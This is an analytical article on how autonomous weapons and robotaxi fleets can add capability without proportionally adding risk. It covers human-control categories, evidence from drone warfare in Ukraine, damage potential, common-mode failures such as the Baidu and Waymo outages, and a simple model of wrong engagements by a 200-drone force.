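# Autonomous systems that add force without adding risk: design principles, oversight and limits

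## What autonomous systems are, and what force and risk mean here

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task by itself once someone switches it on. Examples include toasters, airli autopilots, robotaxis and some missiles. Armies, police forces, rescue services and taxi companies want autonomous systems because a small staff can then run many machines and send them to places that are too dangerous for people or out of radio range. The same independence makes the machines hazardous, because one that goes wrong with nobody watching may continue for some time. A fault in one machine may also be present in every other copy that a force owns.

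Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, treats autonomy as delegation: a machine now does a task that a person used to do. The word therefore describes a task more than a whole machine. A drone that steers itself around a hill may still need a person to release its bomb, which makes it autonomous at flying but not at attacking. With weapons, people mostly argue about the task of choosing and attacking targets. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can pick targets and engage them with no more input from an operator. An engagement is one use of force against one target.

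### Three kinds of human control

A semi-autonomous system does part of a job, then waits for a person to approve the next step. A navigation app works this way when it finds a faster road and asks the driver to accept it. The Altius, a drone from the American arms maker Anduril, also works this way, according to the company's chief executive in 2023. The drone finds a possible target, and an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Noah Tan gives this account in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security. Soldiers call this arrangement "human in the loop".

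A supervised autonomous system keeps operating unless someone stops it ("human on the loop"). An everyday example is a self-driving car with an attentive driver who can steer and brake. A military example is a defensive system on a ship or base that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The system fires without waiting for approval because a salvo arrives too fast for a person to approve each shot. Supervision is useful only to the extent that the person has time to intervene. Scharre warns that a person who has to grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic has "merely the illusion of control".

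A fully autonomous system is one that nobody can watch or correct while it works ("human out of the loop"). An ordinary thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is away, and the owner finds out whether it worked only on returning home. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from the early 1990s, circles over an area, looks for radar signals and dives on whatever emits them. Scharre compares it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The two could carry the same sensor and software and still belong in different categories, because the HARM's crew chooses which radar to attack, while the Harpy's crew chooses only the area to search.

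With a missile like the HARM, approval comes before launch, which is why American policy counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. One approval may also cover several targets if they form what DoD calls a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. Tan shows in Just Security how quickly the distinction can blur. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether a person or the drones selected those targets.

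A machine's category can change even when its parts stay the same. A thermostat with a phone app, for example, becomes a supervised system whenever its owner is looking at the app. Officials add to the confusion by using the terms loosely. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has no rule that an operator must be in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that the required judgment does not mean manual control of the weapon.

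### Autonomy is not complexity

It is tempting to picture autonomy as a ladder of cleverness, with mines at the bottom and thinking machines at the top. But a mine is a pressure plate and a charge, and once a soldier has buried it and walked away, no one supervises it or calls it back. By the test of human control it is fully autonomous. An Altius that recognises vehicles with computer vision and then waits for a yes is vastly more complex and less autonomous. (The Pentagon leaves mines out of Directive 3000.09 all the same, so the official category is narrower than the idea.)

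Complexity matters because it makes a machine's behaviour hard to predict. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which the most rigorous testing has reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest of those rates it would contain some 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but nobody could list the harmful ones in advance. Complexity can also improve safety, because it can let a machine cope with more situations. A simple machine like the mine is easy to predict but cannot tell a tank from a school bus.

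### Force, risk and the kinds of harm

Force here means capability: how many systems an organisation can put to work, how far they reach, how long they keep going and how fast they act. Civilian forces in this sense include a company's robotaxi fleet, a retailer's delivery drones, the drones a mountain rescue team uses to search a valley, and those a police department sends to emergency calls. Autonomy multiplies a force when capability grows proportionally more than the number of people. For example, it multiplies the force of ten pilots flying ten drones if it lets them run a hundred, whereas hiring ten more pilots to fly ten more drones only makes the force bigger.

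Risk is the probability that something goes wrong, multiplied by the harm if it does. Scharre treats the failure as a loss of control, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. This can happen without any part breaking, since the causes of failure DoD lists include operator error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. The harm depends on the task, the surroundings and the system's damage potential, which is how much damage it can do before it stops or someone corrects it.

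Expected harm, the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, is a fair way to compare ordinary errors, but it doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a likelier small error. A one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting one wrong vehicle and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting a hundred of them have the same expected harm, though hardly any commander would treat them as the same danger. The worst case therefore needs separate attention.

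For weapons, the central term is "unintended engagement", which means force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The victims may be civilians, third parties or the operators' own side, and soldiers call the last case fratricide or friendly fire. In June 2026, according to his office, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Pentagon how its next version of the directive would prevent autonomous systems from doing this to American troops. A machine that fires on another country's patrol boat during a crisis could start a war even if it does little physical damage.

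The definition depends on intention, which makes some cases hard to classify. In the early days of the war in Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility, according to NOTUS. The attackers presumably meant to hit that building but not a school, and in such a case a weapon can work perfectly and still kill the wrong people.

These harms usually result from loss of control, but loss of control should also be counted separately, because being unable to recall a force is a problem for its commander even if the force hits nobody. Misuse needs its own category too. If a government orders armed drones to attack protesters and they do exactly as ordered, a safety record that counts only unintended engagements would omit the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of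 Governmental Experts* (2026) that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that such weapons may spread into law enforcement.

### Three versions of the question

Whether risk has to grow as fast as force depends on what "without adding risk" means, and it can mean three things. For example, a force of 100 systems might cause an average of one unintended engagement a year, then grow to 1,000 systems, each used as much as before.

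| Version | Expected unintended engagements a year at 1,000 systems | Risk per system compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Flat risk | 1 | one tenth |
| Slower growth | more than 1 and fewer than 10, say 3 | three tenths |
| Growth in step | 10 | the same |

The table is based on R = N × p × h, where R is risk, N is the number of engagements (or trips, for a taxi fleet), p is the probability that any one of them goes wrong, and h is the average harm when it does. If N rises tenfold, risk stays flat only if p × h falls to a tenth of its old value, and p × h must fall again with every further expansion. If p × h falls and stays lower, but doesn't reach a tenth, risk grows more slowly than force. If p × h doesn't change, risk grows in step with force. If larger numbers bring shared faults or overstretched supervisors, p or h rises along with N, and risk grows faster than force.

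Taken literally, "more force without more risk" means that total risk doesn't rise as force increases. People usually mean that risk grows more slowly than force. When they call a weapon more precise, or a robotaxi safer than a human driver, they are comparing risk per strike or per mile. The US government made this kind of claim in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, which said that automated targeting can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". That may well be true of each strike, but total deaths can still rise if there are more strikes. If a force halves the risk of each strike and carries out three times as many, the expected harm goes up by half.

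Whether the machines add risk also depends on what they replace. Human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States when Scharre wrote. A robotaxi with half a human driver's crash rate lowers that total when it replaces a trip someone would have driven anyway, but raises it when nobody would otherwise have made the trip. Similarly, some military drones replace riskier air strikes, while others make possible attacks that no commander would have ordered with pilots.

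Official policy does not settle whether total risk should stay flat as force grows or may grow in step with it. DoD wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a force could reach that by never firing. The definition does not give a figure for "acceptable" or specify whether the level applies to each engagement, which would let total risk grow with the number of engagements, or to the whole force, which would keep it flat.

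### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Experts disagree about what to count when assessing the risks of autonomous systems. For example, a program might choose coordinates for a hundred drones, each of which flies to the coordinates it receives and explodes there. Because the program selects the targets but the drones carry the warheads, someone who inspects the hardware piece by piece would find no autonomous weapon.

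Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, want to close this gap. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from July 2026, they propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as software that commands munitions. They argue that the Pentagon's definition already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, and that people restrict it to drones only out of habit. Leaving the software out, they add, would exempt the layer that makes the lethal decision from testing and accountability. Ukraine's Delta, a program that combines sensor feeds and tracks whose drone is where, already links thousands of machines, but Bondar and Mande expect such software to take over the full sequence from detection to attack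 only "eventually".

The proposal is strong in that form, but they then stretch it to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that merely summarises intelligence for an officer. Tan, in Just Security, would rather tighten the existing definitions than overhaul them, though the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Tan also thinks autonomy may come to lie more in a mesh of connected platforms than in any single weapon, and asks the Pentagon to clarify where AI agents that plan operations belong.

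A deeper disagreement is whether a weapon is autonomous because of what it can do or because of what its users let it do. Tan considers the users' choice as well as the technology, so an Altius that could run a whole attack by itself is in practice semi-autonomous because its operators keep the final decision. Diplomats in Geneva focused on capability. Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed in September on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. In the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explains that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition and that the purpose of a design does not matter. By that definition, the Altius would seem to count as autonomous however its owners use it. DoD mixes the two approaches, defining autonomous weapons as those that "can" select targets and semi-autonomous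 weapons as those "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

Both tests help in judging risk. The users' choice of mode affects how dangerous the weapon is now, while its capability determines how dangerous it could quickly become if a commander under pressure changed a setting. Outsiders often can't tell which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

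The diplomats' wording may also cover software. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", and a program on a distant server could be one of those components. On the older view, which focuses on hardware, a commander with a thousand drones under one program has a thousand weapons that each carry out instructions. Bondar and Mande would also count the program, as an autonomous weapon with a thousand warheads. Their count is better for estimating harm because a single mistake in the program can send every drone to the wrong place.

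## How much autonomous systems add to a force

Most measurements of what autonomy adds to a force come from the war in Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. However, a person steers many of these drones from start to finish. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI guidance, about half of one percent of that total, according to the same study. The share with AI guidance has probably grown a lot since, but remote control still accounts for much of what drones have achieved in Ukraine.

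### Why remote control limits the gain

The typical strike drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera feed. A mission needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to order the attack. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for one drone hitting one target. A unit with 60 trained people can therefore run 10 to 20 such missions at a time, however many drones it has.

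Autonomy could raise that limit by letting one person direct several drones, but so far most of the measured gain has come from making each mission more likely to succeed. Autonomy also makes it easier to find crews, because a soldier can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, while learning to fly manually took extensive practice.

### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

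The last stretch of an FPV attack is the hardest because jamming can cut the video when the pilot needs it most. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks and confirms a target, and software then follows it in the camera image and steers the drone into it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such attack. The radio link drops several times, the screen shows that the drone is waiting for confirmation, and after lock-on the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". This guidance is semi-autonomous because a person approves the target.

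CSIS's interviewees put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. They also said a target that used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two. At a 15 percent hit rate, a crew of four needs almost seven missions per hit, or about 27 person-missions. At 75 percent, it needs about five person-missions per hit, so the same crew hits five times as many targets in the same number of missions.

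These estimates come from people who build or use the technology, and nobody ran a controlled trial. "Success" is also used loosely, because Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", not on a particular point of the target. The study reports that strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

Other figures point the same way but are weak evidence. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's drone venture advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent for its Bumblebee quadcopter in a sales pamphlet (DroneXL, 2026). UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports ten hits in ten trial launches for the TFL-1, a guidance module now in service with roughly 20 brigades. Ten launches are too few to establish a hit rate, since a module that hits 75 percent of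 the time would still hit all ten targets in about one trial in eighteen. A large gain is believable, but its exact size is unknown.

Even when AI guidance greatly improves each drone, its effect on the whole force can be overstated. Bondar estimated in early 2025 that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, and Breaking Defense (2025) called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones in a fleet become three or four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet hits 2 to 2.5 times as often. To reach a twelve-fold increase, Ukraine would also have to buy several times as many drones and find crews for them.

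### Jamming and distance

Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, needs only simple software to get through jamming. Once the operator has locked onto a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising what it is, and completes the attack even if the link fails. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that every mass-produced version now has such functions by default.

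A force that only wants to overcome jamming, however, can use fibre-optic drones instead of giving its drones more autonomy. A fibre-optic drone trails a cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. According to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, such drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight, which reduces range and payload, and each drone still needs a pilot.

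Over long distances, cables are impractical for controlling drones and radio links are hard to maintain. A source in Russia's security services told the state agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while operators actively control some of those sent against high-value targets, Janes reported in September 2026. These drones navigate autonomously, but people have usually chosen the destination before launch. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already had this kind of autonomy in the 1980s, when they matched camera images to stored pictures of the terrain, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (in English, "Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") points out.

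Autonomous systems may also add endurance by keeping up pressure without rest, but the case for this is mostly argument so far. Columnist Joey Gagnard contends in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that these systems can deny an enemy the lulls that human fatigue creates. That is plausible, but Gagnard offers no measurements, and people still have to charge, arm and launch the machines.

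### Cheap machines in large numbers

The Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first and costs around $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. The Lancet, a more refined Russian drone with similar capabilities, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million in total, while the Lancets would have cost $20 million.

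Autonomy contributes to this by making a crude airframe useful to an ordinary pilot, but Ukraine reached enormous numbers mainly by expanding its factories. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, a June 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn estimate that Ukraine made four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025 and will make five to six million in 2026. A deputy defence minister has said that industry could reach 20 million a year if allies pay for it.

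### Faster decisions and the role of Delta

Recognition software gives a crew more time between identifying a target and impact. CSIS's Ukraine study found that the software had extended the distance at which a drone can identify a target from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 300 metres in 15 seconds and 1 kilometre in 50.

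Much of the delay in war comes earlier, while people work out what is where and who should deal with it. Ukraine fields about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so crews can easily get in each other's way, attack the same vehicle twice or jam a friendly aircraft. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, addresses this problem. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, and developers responded to units' requests by adding functions such as airspace coordination, identification of friendly forces, live video with AI analysis and secure messaging. It now also takes in satellite pictures, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

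Delta makes crews more useful because a scout's sighting can reach everyone who might act on it. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that it joins "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network. But Delta does not fly the drones, so each mission still needs three to six people. Only software that could also assign and steer the drones would reduce that number.

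### People kept out of danger

Uncrewed aircraft keep people away from the front, and no crew needs rescuing when one goes down. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

The largest count comes from Ukraine's ground robots, which carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back. They completed 203,019 missions between January and November 2026, and the monthly total rose from 7,511 to 31,769 over that period. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It* reported these figures, which Ukraine's defence ministry published. Specialists from the state-backed Brave1 technology cluster verify the missions. Many of them would otherwise have sent soldiers along roads that Russian drones watch constantly.

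However, UNITED24 Media describes the robots as remotely operated. People also remotely operated the dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that destroyed Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, in an attack without infantry. Remote control is enough to protect a soldier, so autonomy would add something only by freeing the operator or by keeping the robot moving when its link fails.

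### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the machine, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The statements are compatible if they apply different standards. End-to-end autonomy, as they describe it, means that a machine receives a goal, plans its own route, finds a target and chooses how to strike it. Full autonomy in the sense of operating without human supervision is a much lower standard, which even mines meet.

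The main evidence concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Examples that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, and a pilot could also fly the early version by video, according to C-UAS Hub. Examples from October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered or recalled them in flight. The missing link alone doesn't prove that they chose their own targets, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one. But they also carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for machine vision, and reportedly ran a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. CSIS's Russia study concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about right.

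The evidence for swarming is weaker. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they came upon a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence of group decision-making, but it happened before the modems disappeared from the drones, so a remote operator might have been involved. The drones may also recognise one another by markings on their wings, though the study acknowledges that this is an inference from their appearance and behaviour.

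A strike on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 is better documented. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes about six Molniya drones that flew together without sending radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for an operator's link. The Nvidia computer in the drone that killed three people held unencrypted terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack. An operator had apparently sent that drone to a petrol station to pick out a propane tank by itself. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, although reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other wrecks.

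Russia has therefore very probably used weapons that select targets with nobody able to intervene. How much force they add is unclear, because some of the drones in these attacks failed to explode and the best-known one missed. Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

### The American build-up

The United States has announced far more autonomous capability than it has demonstrated. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the Pentagon would then have to build a fleet with it.

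On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command still needs legislation and has a target date of October 1, 2027. In the meantime, a team called Project Agincourt is to try out ways to link frontline units directly with engineers and companies.

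The program that bears most directly on staffing is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in several domains. The Pentagon opened a competition for it in January 2026 and announced on November 19 that the program had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department will publish the results only when the competition ends, and its announcement did not include the number of vehicles per operator. That number, which depends as much on human attention as on code, would show whether the software multiplies force.

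By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through its Drone Dominance initiative and received fewer than 3,000, according to Horowitz and colleagues. At its average rate for 2025, Ukrainian industry would make 22,320 drones in about two days.

### Counting the staff of a civilian fleet

Robotaxi and delivery companies can express their gain as vehicles per remote worker, but the ratio depends heavily on whom they count. A hypothetical company with 1,000 robotaxis and 20 remote workers on duty around the clock has 50 cars per worker on shift. But covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about 4.2 full-time employees, so the company needs 84 remote workers, or one for every 12 cars. If it also employs 200 people to clean, charge and recover the cars, it has 3.5 cars per employee.

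Even so, keeping 1,000 ordinary taxis on the road around the clock would take about 4,200 drivers, so this imaginary company runs the same number of cars with a fifteenth of the people. Claims about military drones also need to count support staff. When one operator controls a hundred drones, the launch crews, technicians and analysts may still outnumber the pilots the drones replace, so the gain is not necessarily hundredfold.

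### More strikes, or more objectives?

A higher hit rate against a tank is weak evidence of how well drones will do against a defended refinery. Ukrainian officers told researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, that when they send 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended site, about 10 typically arrive. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reported the finding, gives a price of $20,000 to $80,000 per drone. Each arrival therefore costs $200,000 to $1.2 million, roughly 10 to 15 times the price of a single drone.

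Gains also shrink as the enemy adapts. Trimble reports in Aviation Week that the maker of the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone, put the drone's success rate at 10 percent after Russian air defences adjusted, though the company saw early signs of improvement. Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reports that Justin Bronk of RUSI has used Ukraine's difficulties to argue against Western forces relying heavily on drones.

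It is even harder to measure how strikes affect the course of the war. Ukraine's medium- and long-range sorties rose sixfold in ten months while Russia's spring advance shrank by 60 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s E-300 drone bombers come home full of bullet holes*. The strikes may well have helped by wearing down Russian supply lines, but a correlation can't separate their effect from the effects of other changes at the front. A record number of robotaxi trips presents a milder version of this problem, since many of the passengers might otherwise have taken the bus.

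Horowitz and colleagues are more confident that drones mattered. They attribute Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 largely to the growth of its drone operations, and say drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline kill zone. But they think these improvements may not change the chances of a settlement while Vladimir Putin refuses to negotiate.

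## How possible damage grows with number, speed and reach

The range, endurance and ammunition that make an autonomous weapon useful also determine how much harm it can do when something goes wrong. Scharre calls this amount of harm the weapon's damage potential, and it does not depend on how likely a failure is. A weapon that fails once in a million missions can still have a very high damage potential.

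### What damage potential depends on

Scharre starts from inherent hazard, the harm a system could cause by doing its task wrongly in a particular place. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. Hazard also depends on the surroundings, so the same self-driving car is far more dangerous on a crowded street than on a closed track.

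A failing weapon can repeat the harm more often, and over a wider area, the longer it goes uncorrected, the faster it attacks, the more ammunition it carries and the farther it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs and a quadcopter with a pistol could both be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage.

Correction time is easy to underestimate, because someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, yet they and their ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings. These were experts giving one machine their full attention,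 and someone who supervises a hundred drones would probably take longer. If a drone is out of radio contact, no one can correct it for the rest of its mission.

The last step is to add up the damage potential of all identical systems in use at the same time, since they share the same faults. Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because they differ from one another, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake. That is mostly right, but people who work from the same target list or have had the same training share errors too. After crews of the Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, an Army investigation criticised a whole community of operators for "trusting the system without question".

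### Four weapons that hunt radars

To isolate the effect of human control, Scharre adds two hypothetical drones to the comparison of the HARM and the Harpy. Both drones would fire HARM-like missiles and return to base, but only one would need a person to approve each target. All four weapons use the same targeting software, which begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Wrong targets one weapon could hit before a person can step in |
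|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | Which radar to attack | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy | Which area to search | More than 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Whether to attack each target | Hours | 1 |
| Fully autonomous drone | Which area to search | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A HARM can hit the wrong object only if that object is within its sensor's narrow view during its short flight. The Harpy also destroys one target at most, but it searches a wide area for more than 30 times as long, so it is much more likely to encounter something its software misidentifies as a radar. In both cases the crew can stop launching more, but they may not be able to recall Harpies already in the air.

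The semi-autonomous drone roams as widely as a Harpy, but it sends the target's details to an operator before each shot. If the operator wrongly approves a target, one missile hits it, and the operator can refuse the next request. The fully autonomous drone could keep firing until it runs out of missiles, possibly across thousands of miles. Scharre assumes that the operator gets enough information to make a real decision, but an enemy who can jam the link can cut off that information. Jamming is also the main reason a force would want the fully autonomous version.

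Reusable drones create a further danger because a commander could send one to patrol a border during a crisis, before anyone has decided to fight. If the drone is fully autonomous, it could start the fighting by itself. A crew that launches a Harpy, by contrast, has already decided to use force, because the Harpy can't come back.

### A model with 200 drones

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine:

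wrong engagements per failing drone = the smaller of M and r × t

A drone has ammunition for M attacks and can make r attacks per minute, and someone corrects it after t minutes. If M is 4, r is 0.5 and t is 10, the drone has time for five attacks but ammunition for only four, so it makes four mistaken attacks.

The model tends to overestimate wrong attacks because it assumes that a failing drone always finds something to attack and that every attack is wrong. It also leaves out reach. A drone confined to an empty stretch of sea would hit nothing, however much ammunition it carried, so a fuller model would add a third limit, the number of wrong targets within reach. The Harpy and the HARM both have an M of 1 but differ in this limit. The model counts engagements, not deaths, so its result has to be multiplied by the harm each engagement does to give the total harm.

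Suppose a force sends 200 of these drones on a mission, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing independently, for example because of a damaged sensor. On average, 0.2 drones fail per mission and make 0.8 wrong engagements. About 82 percent of missions have no such failure, and about 16 percent have exactly one. In about two missions per million, five drones fail and make 20 wrong engagements.

Now suppose that all 200 drones also share a flaw, and that each mission has a 0.0005 chance of meeting the conditions that trigger it. When that happens, each drone makes four wrong engagements, 800 in total, within about eight minutes. The flaw adds 0.0005 × 800, or 0.4, to the average number of wrong engagements per mission. That is half as much as the separate failures contribute, so a commander who looked only at averages would fix the sensors first. But a force that flew one such mission a day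 would have a one-in-six chance of triggering the flaw in any given year.

### When many machines fail together

In what engineers call a common-mode failure, the same flaw disables many systems at once. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it.

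Machines can also fail together without sharing a faulty part. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant because they stood on low ground behind the same flood walls. Drones from different makers could share a weakness if they all depend on one satellite navigation system or one map.

The best recent evidence comes from robotaxis. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the roads of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Gioino compares the outage with a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, which knocked out traffic signals and left robotaxis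 from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 blocking roads and emergency vehicles.

In another recent Waymo case, every car had the same flaw but few failed at once. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). US regulators said that all the recalled cars had the flaw (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The problem returned that autumn. Rivers counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 cars.

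The eleven Waymo incidents were spread over about six weeks because the cars came across closed lanes one or a few at a time, whereas a hundred cars stopped in one evening in Wuhan because whatever went wrong reached the whole group together. The 800 wrong engagements in the model therefore require both a shared flaw and a shared trigger. Shared triggers are more likely in war than in city traffic, because an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one drone can put the same decoy everywhere.

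Waymo's record also shows that correcting a shared flaw can take months, even for a company that can update or withdraw its cars at any time. The first incidents dated from April and May, and similar ones were still happening in November. A fleet can have a low average error rate even when every car has the same flaw. Over the same period, Waymo was reporting 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers.

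### Ways to shrink the worst case

The table shows what several changes would do to the damage from the shared flaw in the 200-drone model. Separate failures are left out.

| Change | Worst case (wrong engagements) | Chance of a mass failure per mission | Average wrong engagements per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Correction after 4 minutes | 400 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.2 |
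| One engagement before a check | 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Four software versions | 200 at best | About 1 in 500 | 0.4 |
| One engagement and four versions | 50 at best | About 1 in 500 | 0.1 |

Faster correction reduces the worst case only if it stops the drones before they run out of ammunition, which takes eight minutes. Cutting the correction time from ten minutes to eight therefore achieves nothing. If the drones attacked ten times as fast, they would run out in 48 seconds, and someone would have to stop them within 12 seconds to hold each one to a single wrong engagement. No person could reliably notice, understand and stop a mass failure in that time. Doubling the ammunition to eight attacks per drone raises the worst case only from 800 to 1,000 wrong engagements, because the drones would be stopped at ten minutes, before they had used it all.

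A simple operating limit, making each drone stop for a check after one attack, cuts the worst case to 200 wrong attacks. It can't cut it further, because all 200 drones may make their first attack before anyone sees a result. The limit also works only if the check reveals that the attack was wrong. It reduces the force available, because drones that are working properly have to wait too, and one without a radio link may have to fly home with three-quarters of its ammunition.

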